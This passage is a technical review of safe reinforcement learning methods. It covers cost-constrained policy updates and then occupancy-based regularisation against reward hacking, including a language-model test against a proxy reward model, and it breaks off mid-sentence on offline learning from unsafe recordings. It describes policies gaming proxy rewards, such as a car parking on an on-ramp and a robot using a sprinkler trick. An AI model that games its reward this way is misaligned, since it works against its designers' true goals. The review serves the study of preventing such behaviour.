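The exact divergence depends on the new policy's cost, which nobody knows before running that policy. C-TRPO therefore predicts the change in cost from the current policy's cost advantages, as CPO does. After the usual quadratic approximation, the trust region becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\big(H+\beta\,\phi''(m)\,b\,b^\top\big)\Delta\;\le\;\delta,$$

where $m$ is the current margin and $b$ is the gradient of the cost. The new term squeezes the ellipsoid in the direction in which cost changes, and it squeezes harder as the margin shrinks.

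The two-parameter example, with $g=(1,0)$, $b=(0.6,0.8)$ and steps of at most 0.1, shows the difference from CPO. In the table, $b$ serves as the gradient of an ordinary cost, $\beta=1$, and $\phi(x)=x\log x$, the barrier that Milosevic and colleagues chose for their experiments.

| Margin | CPO: change in return | CPO: change in cost | C-TRPO: change in return | C-TRPO: change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
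| 5 | +0.100 | +0.060 | +0.097 | +0.052 |
| 1 | +0.100 | +0.060 | +0.091 | +0.033 |
| 0.1 | +0.100 | +0.060 | +0.082 | +0.007 |
| 0.03 | +0.094 | +0.030 | +0.081 | +0.002 |
| Almost 0 | +0.080 | 0 | +0.080 | 0 |

CPO moves toward the cost limit without slowing down and changes direction only at the last step. C-TRPO changes direction much earlier and ends up moving in the same direction as CPO. *CSPO* (2026), a later paper on safe reinforcement learning, likewise describes C-TRPO's updates near the limit as conservative but stable. As $\beta$ approaches zero, C-TRPO becomes CPO.

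The barrier $x\log x$ is softer than $-\log x$. With this barrier, and with the new policy as its first argument, the practical divergence equals the remaining margin at the limit instead of infinity. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, a learner whose margin is below about 0.01 can therefore step all the way to the limit. The algorithm still rejects any step that it predicts will exceed the limit.

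A wrong prediction can still make the policy unsafe, and training may start from an unsafe policy. The barrier is undefined outside the safe set, so C-TRPO takes recovery steps there like CPO's. Milosevic and colleagues found that a learner that started out unsafe could get stuck at the limit. They therefore continue the recovery until cost falls to 80% of the limit, for example to 20 when the limit is 25, before the learner resumes pursuing reward.

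### How C-TRPO performed

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. Besides return and final cost, they measured *cost regret*, which adds up how far cost exceeded the limit throughout training. The usual limit in this benchmark is 25.

| Task | Return: CPO | Return: C-TRPO | Final cost: CPO | Final cost: C-TRPO | Regret: CPO | Regret: C-TRPO |
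|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,107 | 3,099 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,824 | 2,834 | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,696 | 1,669 | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,570 | 5,513 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 |
| Racecar, circle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| Point, goal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
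| Point, push | 0.7 | 0.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 |
| Car, button | 1.1 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO gave up almost no return, and on three of the speed-limit tasks it cut regret by 70% to 91%. On the last three tasks, where a robot must steer around hazards, it barely differed from CPO and finished with a cost above 25 every time. The starting policy may explain part of this difference. An untrained robot can hardly move fast enough to break a speed limit, so it starts inside the safe set, but it can easily run into a hazard.

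P3O, a method that penalises violations, had lower regret than C-TRPO on six of the eight tasks. On some of them, the lower regret came with a low return, with 5.7 on the point robot's goal task and 0.9 on the racecar's circle task.

The long recovery phase accounts for some of C-TRPO's advantage, since adding it to CPO made CPO safer too. But C-TRPO without the recovery phase had lower regret than CPO with it, so the barrier also helped. Accurate cost estimates also matter. When Milosevic and colleagues added random noise to the cost predictions on the ant task, regret rose with the amount of noise, while return fell only slightly.

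### When the limit is zero

Costs can't be negative, so when the cost limit is zero, no policy can have a cost below it. The barrier then has no safe interior in which to keep the policy, and C-TRPO is left with little more than its recovery step.

Kanwar and colleagues show why recovery alone can fail. Suppose a driver can stay parked or drive to a crossing, where it can speed or give way. Only speeding risks a crash, and only giving way at the crossing earns a reward. The best policy always drives to the crossing and gives way. But a driver that still speeds occasionally has a cost above zero, so CPO takes the step that lowers cost fastest, and driving to the crossing more often would raise the cost. A step also can't reduce the chance of speeding to exactly zero, because the KL divergence from the old policy would then be infinite. With exact costs, recovery therefore never ends. A driver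 that starts by driving to the crossing half the time never goes more often, so it never earns more than half of the best return.

Their method, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), asks for less at each step. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. The update maximises return subject to

$$J_c(\pi)\;\le\;J_c(\pi_k)-\zeta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),$$

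so each step has to achieve a fraction $\zeta$ of the best possible cost reduction. At $\zeta=1$ this is CPO with a limit of zero. With a lower $\zeta$, the driver can spend part of the step on learning to give way instead of staying parked. Kanwar and colleagues prove that in finite problems the exact update brings cost down to the lowest achievable level. If $\zeta$ is below 1, return also converges to the best that any policy with that cost can earn.

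Solving this exactly is numerically fragile for a large network. The practical algorithm computes two full-length steps, $\Delta_r$ for return and $\Delta_c$ for cost, and mixes them:

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_r+\mu\,\Delta_c,$$

with $\mu$ just large enough to achieve the required cost reduction. Both steps lie inside the trust region's ellipsoid, so the mixture does too.

In the two-parameter example, $\Delta_r=(0.1,0)$ raises cost by 0.06 and $\Delta_c=(-0.06,-0.08)$ lowers it by 0.1. With $\zeta=0.75$, the step must lower cost by 0.075, which gives $\mu=0.84$ and a step of $(-0.035,-0.068)$. Return falls by 0.035, compared with 0.06 in a pure recovery step. The exact solution would raise return by 0.008, because it would use the whole permitted length and the mixture uses only three quarters of it. Kanwar and colleagues guarantee a gain in return only if the cost step does not itself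 lower return, a condition this example fails.

Every method trained for 20 million steps on seven tasks with a limit of zero, using $\zeta=0.75$ throughout. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation and the average return when episodes with a violation count as zero.

| Task | Clean episodes: SB-TRPO | CPO | C-TRPO | Return from clean episodes: SB-TRPO | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
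| Car, circle | 99% | 99% | 97% | 7.5 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Point, push | 79% | 77% | 83% | 0.33 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| Car, push | 71% | 93% | 88% | 0.38 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Point, goal | 68% | 86% | 88% | 1.6 | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| Car, goal | 66% | 82% | 89% | 1.4 | −0.73 | −1.9 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 860 | 880 | 4.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% | 99% | 97% | 48 | −3.8 | −18 |

SB-TRPO is the only one of the three that does something useful on every task, but it is less safe than the other two on both goal tasks, where about a third of its episodes include a violation. Neither result is acceptable for a robot working near people. On the hopper, FOCOPS, a relative of CPO that needs less computation, did better still, with a return of 970 and no violations, though the differences there are well within the spread between runs.

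Kanwar and colleagues also measured the angle between each update and the reward gradient. On the car's circle task, SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees, so they raised return. CPO's and C-TRPO's updates were mostly at 90 degrees or more, a sign that both methods spent much of training in recovery. In recordings of the same task, the cars trained with CPO and C-TRPO moved back and forth near the centre instead of circling.

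With the limit raised to 15, the older methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more return. On the harder tasks, they gained a little return but became clearly less safe. For SB-TRPO, varying $\zeta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 produced a nearly linear trade-off between return and safety.

### Making every step solvable

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for recovery steps by replacing the limit with a penalty on the predicted excess cost:

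$$\max_\pi\;L_{\pi_k}(\pi)-\sigma\,\max\big(0,\;\text{predicted cost}-\ell\big)\quad\text{subject to the KL limit}.$$

Every policy in the trust region is now a candidate. If the original problem has a solution and $\sigma$ is large enough, the penalised problem has the same solution. In the two-parameter example, when the learner is too far over the limit to get back in one step, $\sigma=5$ gives a step that lowers cost by 0.098 and return by 0.045. CPO's recovery step lowers cost by 0.100 and return by 0.060, so the penalised step loses a quarter less return for almost the same reduction in cost.

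Sun and colleagues prove that violations never grow from one update to the next, whatever the starting policy, but the proof applies to a version of the algorithm with extra safety margins that would make the update steps very small. The algorithm they ran drops those margins and uses PPO-style clipping.

With a cost limit of 25, FCPO had the highest return on all eight tasks and met the limit on six, while CPO met it on four. FCPO exceeded the limit on both goal tasks, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4, slightly worse than CPO's 26.5 and 30.3. These figures may be unreliable because they come from policies trained with a single random seed, and the results for CPO and P3O on the car's circle task are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. FCPO also uses a different optimiser from CPO, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from making every step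 solvable.

### Cost or a high-risk policy

All three methods need a cost signal at every step of training, plus a way to predict how cost will change. Separation doesn't need a cost signal if someone supplies a high-risk policy or recordings of one, but it then has to estimate the ratio between two occupancies, which is harder than estimating an average cost.

The cost-based methods also rely on convexity, which a separation constraint doesn't provide. C-TRPO's barrier is convex because cost is linear in the occupancy. Suppose the limit applied to overlap instead, so that the learner at the fork could turn left either at most 10% of the time or at least 90%. A barrier for this limit would be finite on both intervals and infinite between them, so it couldn't be convex. It would still keep a learner in the interval where it started, even if that was the wrong one.

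The guarantee that violations never grow would also be a problem under an overlap limit, though it is harmless under a cost limit. Some learners at the fork must temporarily increase their overlap before they can get below the limit, and the guarantee would rule this out. Fixed weights on state-action pairs avoid both problems by turning separation into an ordinary cost limit. C-TRPO could enforce that limit alongside the original one, since it handles several limits by adding a barrier for each.

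When crashes are rare, a cost-based method can treat a reckless driver as safe. Kanwar and colleagues partly blame such sparse signals for the violations that remained on the harder tasks, where a robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard and learns little from near misses. Cost-based methods eventually correct this error, because a learner that keeps crashing keeps recording costs. Measuring overlap with a high-risk policy, however, never reveals a hazard that the policy has missed.

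Far from the cost limit, C-TRPO's barrier has little effect and the update is close to plain TRPO. The barrier also measures distance from the limit only in average cost. A car that always stops a centimetre from a cliff and one that stays a kilometre away both have zero cost, so they have the same margin. SB-TRPO has the same weakness. On the circle task, some of its policies reached almost zero cost and then went back to crossing the boundary for a while. Kanwar and colleagues attribute this to the update, which doesn't measure how close a safe policy is to unsafe regions. Separation from a high-risk policy could provide such a measure, provided that the high-risk policy's occupancy covers the approach to the cliff as well as the fall.

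No published test clearly compares the two approaches. The experiments on C-TRPO, SB-TRPO and FCPO include only cost-based methods. *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* does not name its seven baselines, which may include CPO or C-TRPO. Comparing results from separate papers would be unreliable. C-TRPO's hopper earned a reward of 1,669 in its inventors' test and 4.2 in the one with a limit of zero. P3O's humanoid finished with a cost of 4.2 according to Milosevic and colleagues and 286 according to Sun and colleagues, even with the same number of training steps. A fair test would run sTRPO and C-TRPO on the same tasks with the same limit, and would count the simulator steps that sTRPO uses to train its unsafe policy.

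## Steering away from a reward-hacking policy with a trained classifier

A cost limit requires someone to write down the cost. In reward hacking, the written objective is itself the problem, and the designer may have nothing better than a policy that visibly misbehaves. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) trains a classifier to tell two policies apart and uses its output to pull a learner towards a safe policy. The first version of the paper, *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (March 2024), also pushes learners away from a reward-hacking policy. Those runs are the most detailed published results on keeping a learner's occupancy away from a bad policy's.

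### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking is loosely defined as scoring well on a proxy reward and badly on the true reward. This definition does not specify what counts as a proxy or how low the true reward must be. For example, training on the exact opposite of the true reward also lowers the true reward, but nobody would call that a reasonable proxy. And a chatbot that produces nonsense has hacked its reward, but it is not obvious that one with mediocre answers has.

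Laidlaw and colleagues answer both questions using a *base policy*, such as an imitation of ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a correlation $r>0$ with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, high average speed and short commutes are correlated in normal driving. The correlation no longer holds when a car parks on the on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

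*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) instead defines hacking as a single training update that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Suppose the base policy has a true return of 5, and an update lowers the learner's true return from 10 to 8 while raising its proxy return. The update is hacking by this definition but not by the first.

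### From a classifier to a reward

Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, repeats four steps:

1. Run the learner and the other policy, and collect a batch of trajectories from each.
2. Train a classifier that takes a state-action pair and outputs a score $z(s,a)$, high for the learner's pairs and low for the other policy's.
3. Add a multiple of the score to the proxy reward of every pair in the learner's batch.
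4. Update the learner on the altered rewards with PPO.

The classifier minimises a standard loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\sum_{s,a}\Big[d_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1+e^{-z(s,a)}\big)+d_H(s,a)\log\big(1+e^{z(s,a)}\big)\Big],$$

where $d_H$ is the other policy's occupancy. At a single pair, write $p$ for the learner's share and $q$ for the other policy's. The slope of the loss in $z$ is $(qe^z-p)/(1+e^z)$, which is zero when $e^z=p/q$. A perfectly trained classifier therefore outputs $\log(p/q)$, the log of the density ratio. This is exactly the reward that a policy gradient needs to change the KL divergence, and the learner gets it without modelling either occupancy.

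With $\tilde R$ for the proxy, the altered reward is

$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\lambda\,z(s,a).$$

*Attraction* and *repulsion* differ only in the choice of the other policy and the sign of $\lambda$. For attraction, the other policy is a safe one and $\lambda$ is positive, which penalizes the learner for visiting state-action pairs that the safe policy seldom visits. For repulsion, the other policy is the hacking one and $\lambda$ is negative.

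Suppose the hacking policy spends 60% of its time parked on the ramp and 40% driving, while the learner spends 20% parked and 80% driving. The score is $\log(0.2/0.6)=-1.10$ for parking and $\log(0.8/0.4)=0.69$ for driving. With $\lambda=-1$, the learner loses 1.10 for each step it is parked and gains 0.69 for each step it drives. The average score over the learner's time is 0.33, which is the KL divergence of the learner from the hacking policy.

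Practical choices also affect separation. In the glucose simulator, results improved when the classifier received only the patient's glucose readings, without the full history or the insulin doses. The classifier can't detect differences that don't show up in its inputs. A designer using repulsion could therefore leave out irrelevant actions, such as honking the horn, so that the learner gets no credit for them. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried total variation and the Wasserstein distance in place of KL and found both relatively unstable.

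The later chi-squared version replaces $\lambda z$ with a multiple of $e^z$, which can become very large, so ORPO clips the added term. Without the clip, numerical errors stopped training. Making the clip ten times tighter or looser had little effect.

### What the classifier's loss reveals about overlap

The loss also gives an upper bound on overlap, by an original derivation. At a single pair, the loss can't fall below its value at $e^z=p/q$:

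$$p\log\frac{p+q}{p}+q\log\frac{p+q}{q}\;\ge\;\log 4\cdot\min(p,q).$$

The two sides are equal when $p=q$ and when either share is zero, and concavity covers the cases between. Adding up over all pairs gives

$$O\;\le\;\frac{\mathcal{L}(z)}{\log 4}.$$

A classifier that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of $\log 4\approx1.39$, which gives an upper bound of 1 on the overlap, and this is true of any two policies. With a loss of 0.2, the overlap is at most 0.14. A poor classifier only loosens the bound, so it can't make two similar policies look separate. The bound holds only if the loss is measured on fresh trajectories, because a network can memorise the ones it trained on.

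This helps a designer check a separation constraint, but it helps less with steering, which depends on the score at each state-action pair.

### When the two policies barely overlap

Those individual scores carry little information once the policies visit few of the same state-action pairs. If the learner visits a pair that the hacking policy never visits, raising the score there always lowers the loss, so the optimal score is infinite. A real network stops at a finite score that depends on how long it trained.

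More data improves the classifier's scores only slowly. In the traffic simulator, where each batch contains 40,000 steps, a state-action pair that accounts for one in a million of the hacking policy's steps appears 0.04 times per batch on average. A pair that accounts for one in a trillion almost never appears. The scores of the two pairs should differ by 13.8, but the data usually look the same for both because neither pair appears in the batch.

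Attraction corrects this kind of error because, if the classifier's score is too high somewhere, the learner moves back to state-action pairs that both policies visit, where the classifier has data. Repulsion rewards the learner for staying where the classifier lacks data, and this bonus can grow larger than the task reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound on the error in the estimated ratio, averaged over the state-action pairs that the policy being compared with the learner visits. Part of the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes sixteen times as much data. The average is well suited to keeping a learner near a safe policy, because the learner then mostly visits the same pairs, but it gives almost no weight to the pairs a learner visits once it has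 moved away from a hacking policy.

Clipping keeps the bonus finite but changes what the learner optimises. Once nearly every score exceeds the clip in magnitude, the bonus is a fixed amount for state-action pairs that the learner visits more than the hacking policy does, and minus that amount for the rest. Apart from a constant, this is the cost that lowers overlap. In the March 2024 experiments, the clip was 0.1 in the pandemic simulator and 10 in traffic, so the pandemic learner's objective may have been closer to overlap than to KL.

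### The repulsion experiment of March 2024

In each of four simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy reward while pushing them away from the reward-hacking policy. They tested fourteen strengths of this repulsion, with five runs at each. One version compared state-action occupancies, and another compared only action probabilities. The table gives the median true reward they reported for each version and for attraction based on the KL divergence between occupancies. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and higher is better.

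| Task | Safe policy | Hacking policy | Repulsion, occupancy | Repulsion, actions | Attraction, occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 5.59 | 1.98 | 6.86 | 8.54 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.07 | −58.23 | −1.25 | −0.93 |
| Glucose | −72.64 | −599.02 | −93.15 | −10.37 | −48.9 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −14.23 | −8.35 | −11.73 | −2.65 |

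Occupancy repulsion beat the safe policy only in traffic. It did slightly worse than the safe policy in the tomato grid, and worse by a larger margin in glucose and pandemic. Action repulsion did slightly worse than the hacking policy in two tasks but had the best result in the other two. Attraction beat the safe policy in all four tasks.

Traffic is the environment where occupancy repulsion succeeded convincingly. At strengths of 0.001, 0.0025 and 0.005, it gave medians between −1,066 and −1,086, with standard deviations of 14 or less across the five runs. That is about half the safe policy's loss and close to what training on the true reward achieves. The hack in traffic is a single conspicuous behaviour, parking on the ramp, and a car that avoids it can do little except drive. But doubling the strength from 0.005 to 0.01 took the median to −204,988, more than three times worse than hacking.

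Elsewhere the results depend heavily on the strength chosen, and the figures in the table above are often not a method's best. In glucose, for instance, both repulsion figures come from the strength with the least variation between runs. The next table gives the best median at any strength, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Task | Repulsion, occupancy | Repulsion, actions |
|---|---|---|
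| Tomato grid | 5.59 (0.32) | 5.84 (2.88) |
| Traffic | −1.06 (23.4) | −1.27 (112.6) |
| Glucose | −23.1 (108.3) | −10.3 (83.9) |
| Pandemic | −5.25 (12.8) | −8.06 (4.5) |

By this measure, the winner changes in two of the four tasks. Action repulsion now wins in the tomato grid and loses in pandemic, and it no longer fails in traffic. Occupancy repulsion also beats the safe policy by a wide margin in glucose and pandemic. But the best of fourteen noisy medians will look good partly by chance, and the spreads are worryingly large. In glucose, a single run at about −290,000, with the other four near the median, would produce the spread shown. A designer would also need the true reward to pick the best strength, and would not need the proxy if the true reward were available.

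In the tomato grid, occupancy repulsion is less sensitive to its strength than action repulsion. Under occupancy repulsion, six of the fourteen strengths gave medians between 4.37 and 5.59. Under action repulsion, ten of the fourteen gave a median of exactly zero, so the robot avoided the sprinkler trick but accomplished nothing. However, the experiment can't settle whether comparing occupancies works better than comparing actions.

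The medians also stay nearly constant across many repulsion strengths, which suggests that strong repulsion pushes the learner as far from the hacking policy as it can go. In pandemic, eight strengths of action repulsion gave a median of exactly −12.92. In glucose, ten strengths gave medians between −10.3 and −10.6, although the strongest was a thousand times the weakest. A learner that was still balancing the task against separation would respond to such a large change in strength.

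The glucose result is also suspicious because it is four times better than training on the true reward. The proxy there favours saving money on insulin, so a learner pushed away from the hacking policy's actions may simply have given a lot of insulin. If that ended episodes early, the patient would accumulate fewer penalties without being any healthier. The published tables don't show whether this happened, but the result is weak evidence for action repulsion as a safety method.

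Repulsion is supposed to help when no safe policy is available. But Laidlaw and colleagues started training from the safe policy in the traffic, glucose and pandemic environments, apparently including the repulsion runs. They tested repulsion without starting from a safe policy only in the tomato grid.

### Why attraction is easier to tune

Too little attraction lets the learner hack the reward. In traffic, halving the best strength lowered the median from −1,252 to −53,388. Too much attraction is much less dangerous, because it usually returns the learner to roughly the safe policy. At a hundred times the best strength, the traffic learner scored −2,145, close to the safe policy's −2,280. Glucose was the exception, with medians as low as −127,000 under strong attraction, still far above the hacking policy's −599,000.

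If repulsion from the reward-hacking policy is too weak, the learner hacks, and if it is too strong, the learner can end up with any policy that is sufficiently different. A cautious designer who doesn't know the right strength can err toward more attraction, but with repulsion it isn't safe to err in either direction.

Divergence from a safe policy can also be used to detect reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how well this works using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacking policy diverges more from the safe policy than a randomly chosen non-hacking one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Occupancy KL came closer to 1 than action KL did. A detector based on distance from a known hacking policy would miss any hack that policy doesn't use.

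Laidlaw and colleagues left their early repulsion results out of the version they published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. Its abstract and list of contributions present only attraction by chi-squared divergence, and its experiments cover only learners pulled towards a base policy.

In their place is a guarantee based on the correlation $r$. Let $x$ be the learner's gain over the base policy in average proxy reward, divided by the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, and let $y$ be the same quantity for the true reward. Then

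$$y\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(x-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the learner's occupancy from the base policy's. The better the proxy, the further the learner may stray. The bound requires that the learner never visit a pair that the base policy never visits, and it has no counterpart for repulsion, because distance from a hacking policy doesn't reveal whether the proxy can still be trusted.

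The 2025 version also adds a test on a language model. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a much larger reward model stands in for the true reward. Training without regularisation lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 and training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. When another model compared the answers with the base model's, the trained models won slightly more than half the time in the median run under either penalty. One of the five KL runs showed clear reward hacking and won only 12% of the time.

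### A worst-case version

Both of the 2026 follow-ups concern attraction. Liu and colleagues start from the fact that many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. They train the policy against the worst of them. For any policy, they can work out this worst reward exactly, and it gives

$$y\;\ge\;r\,x-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-x^2}.$$

This is the tightest bound possible given only $r$, $x$ and $\chi^2$, and it can be much tighter than the earlier bound when the proxy is poor. With $r=0.4$, $x=1$ and $\chi^2=5$, it guarantees that $y$ is at least −1.4, while the earlier bound allows −2.6. Both bounds turn positive at the same point, when $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the new bound can't certify that a policy is free of hacking when the old one fails to, but it does improve the training objective.

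A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time, acceleration and the gap between cars. The worst-case weights show which features the policy neglects. In tests on the four simulators and a language model, with five runs each, the general version had the highest worst-case reward and stayed competitive on the true reward. The feature-based version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features left out of training.

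This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a method trained on the worst case ought to win on the worst case. A test with 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each level of correlation is more informative. In the traffic and pandemic environments, the general version had a higher average and less variation than ORPO across a wide range of levels. Liu and colleagues left out trajectories that visit state-action pairs the reference policy never visits, where the worst case is unboundedly bad, and reported the share of such pairs separately.

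Liu and colleagues' most important finding for separation is that the original ORPO code trained its classifier too little in traffic. The classifier's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout training, which is $\log 4$, the loss of a classifier that gives every pair a score of zero. In the March 2024 traffic runs, Laidlaw and colleagues had let the classifier pass over the data only once per round. When Liu and colleagues raised this to 200 passes, the loss dropped below 0.2 within a round. Retraining with the better classifier improved the ORPO policy's worst-case reward and reduced the time it spent on pairs that the reference policy never visits.

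The loss could also be flat because attraction works so well that the two policies are nearly identical, in which case no classifier can do better than $\log 4$. The classifier may also memorise a batch over 200 passes, so a loss of 0.2 on the training data doesn't prove that overlap is below 0.14. Undertraining doesn't seem to be universal either. In glucose, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the classifier's output matched the exact log ratio well, and Liu and colleagues found that longer training brought little improvement.

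Still, if the classifier was as weak in the repulsion runs, the tables show how repulsion performs with a poor estimate of where the hacking policy goes. A better classifier might steer the learner more accurately, but it would also give larger scores to state-action pairs that the hacking policy never visits, where repulsion already goes wrong.

### When no weight gives the right ranking

Opryshko and colleagues asked whether attraction could pick out the intended behaviour even in principle. In each of four small grid worlds they trained a safe policy in a version without the hack, a hacking policy on the observed reward, and an intended policy on the true reward. They then computed

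$$F(\pi)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,D(\pi)$$

for all three, where $J$ is the observed return and $D$ is the divergence from the safe policy's occupancy. The question is whether any positive $\lambda$ ranks the intended policy first.

The weight has to be small enough that the intended policy beats the safe one, and large enough that the intended policy also beats the hacking one. Suppose the observed returns are 10 for the safe policy, 14 for the intended one and 30 for the hacking one, and the intended policy's divergence is 2. The intended policy beats the safe one only if $\lambda<2$. If the hacking policy's divergence is 12, the intended policy beats it only if $\lambda>1.6$, so a weight of 1.8 works. If the hacking policy's divergence is only 3, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 16, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

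Both divergences would often be infinite for deterministic policies, so Opryshko and colleagues made the policies random in two ways. In the first, the policy chose actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value (softmax). In the second, it chose a random action 5% of the time. The table shows the share of ten runs in which at least one weight works.

| Randomness | Divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
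|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | Square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen cases, no weight worked in any run. In rocks and diamonds, for example, a switch makes each rock worth +10 instead of −1 in the observed reward, while diamonds stay at +1. Hacking raises the observed reward so much that any penalty strong enough to deter it also deters legitimate improvement.

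The test is stricter than the goal Laidlaw and colleagues set for ORPO, which is to improve on a base policy, not to find the best one. A weight that fails here might still favour some fourth policy that is better than the safe one. Opryshko and colleagues also did not train any learner with ORPO for this comparison. The results differ greatly between the two kinds of randomness, so they depend heavily on details that have little to do with hacking. Opryshko and colleagues propose a rival method, which forecasts how learning from each new experience would change the policy and discards experiences that would make it worse by the learner's current standards. This method needs no safe policy, but it needs initial data that contain no hacking.

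The same test gives a different result for repulsion (another original calculation). With a weight $\kappa$ on the divergence from the hacking policy, that policy's own bonus is zero, so a large enough $\kappa$ always ranks the intended policy above it. With returns of 14 and 30 as before and a divergence of 4 between the two policies, any $\kappa$ above 4 is enough.

The risk now is that a useless policy will score higher than the intended one. An idle policy with a return of 0 and a divergence of 5 from the hacking policy does so once $\kappa$ passes 14, so weights between 4 and 14 work. If the idle policy's divergence is 8, it scores higher once $\kappa$ passes 3.5, and no weight works. The robot that stopped watering tomatoes under action repulsion fits this pattern, and the traffic learner that collapsed when its repulsion doubled may fit it too.

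## Keeping away from recorded unsafe behaviour

The repulsion experiments on reward hacking ran both policies again in every round of training. A carmaker with crash records or a hospital with records of harmful doses can't do that safely. Their data is the kind that OSIL assumes, with a few recordings labelled bad, many unlabelled ones, and no reward or cost for any step. The learner has to work from these recordings alone, and nobody sees how its policy behaves until training is over. The bad runs are usually good at the task, so copying the whole collection would produce a capable but dangerous policy.

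### Ratios instead of fresh runs

An offline learner can't drive around to find out its own occupancy $d_\pi$. It works instead with the ratio $w=d_\pi/d_U$, where $d_U$ is the occupancy of the unlabelled recordings. A pair with $w=3$ is one that the learner would visit three times as often as the recorded drivers did. Averages over the learner's future driving then become weighted averages over old recordings:

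$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,f(s,a)=\sum_{s,a} d_U(s,a)\,w(s,a)\,f(s,a).$$

Only some sets of weights belong to a possible policy, namely those that satisfy the Bellman flow equations. Multiply the equation for each state by an arbitrary number $\nu(s)$ and add them all up. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim d_U}\big[w(s,a)\,\big(\nu(s)-\gamma\,\nu(s')\big)\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mu}[\nu(s_0)],$$

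where $s'$ is the state that came next in the recording. Weights that satisfy this for every choice of $\nu$ describe an achievable occupancy. Both sides are averages over recorded steps and starting states, so the learner can check them without a simulator. Methods built this way carry the name DICE, for *distribution correction estimation*. Most of them turn the weights into a policy by *weighted behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict the recorded actions and counts each step $w$ times.

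The ratio between two sets of recordings comes from a classifier trained to tell them apart, as in ORPO. ORPO has to keep training its classifier as the policy changes, but this one needs training only once because both sets are fixed, for example the bad recordings, with occupancy $d_B$, and the unlabelled ones.

Weighting the unlabelled collection can't create behaviour that it doesn't contain, such as giving way at the crossing if no recorded driver ever did. A large unlabelled collection also can't make up for a shortage of bad recordings, because a poor estimate of $d_B$ makes the estimate of $d_B/d_U$ poor too.

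### Subtracting the bad recordings

SafeDICE (2023) treats the unlabelled collection as a mixture of bad driving and good driving. If a share $\eta$ of it is bad, the good part is whatever remains after subtraction:

$$d_G=\frac{d_U-\eta\,d_B}{1-\eta}.$$

The learner then imitates $d_G$ with standard DICE training.

Suppose the unlabelled drivers at the fork turn left off one cliff on 40% of trips, turn right off the other on 10%, and go straight on 50%. All the bad recordings show left turns. With $\eta=0.4$, subtraction removes every left turn and leaves a target with 83% straight trips and 17% right turns. The learner then turns right more often than the original drivers did, because none of the bad recordings showed right turns.

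The answer also depends on the share $\eta$, which nobody has measured. If the designer guesses 0.2, the target still turns left on a quarter of trips. Seo and colleagues' method involves the same unknown share. They call it notoriously hard to identify, and they avoid estimating it.

In their 2024 paper on UNIQ, a rival method, Hoang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that removing unsafe behaviour from an unlabelled collection leaves something worth imitating only if the collection was good to begin with. If the collection records aimless driving, for example, removing the crashes doesn't give the policy good driving to imitate.

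### Moving as far away as possible

UNIQ looks for a policy far from the bad recordings instead of a good policy to copy. It learns a reward function $r$ together with the policy:

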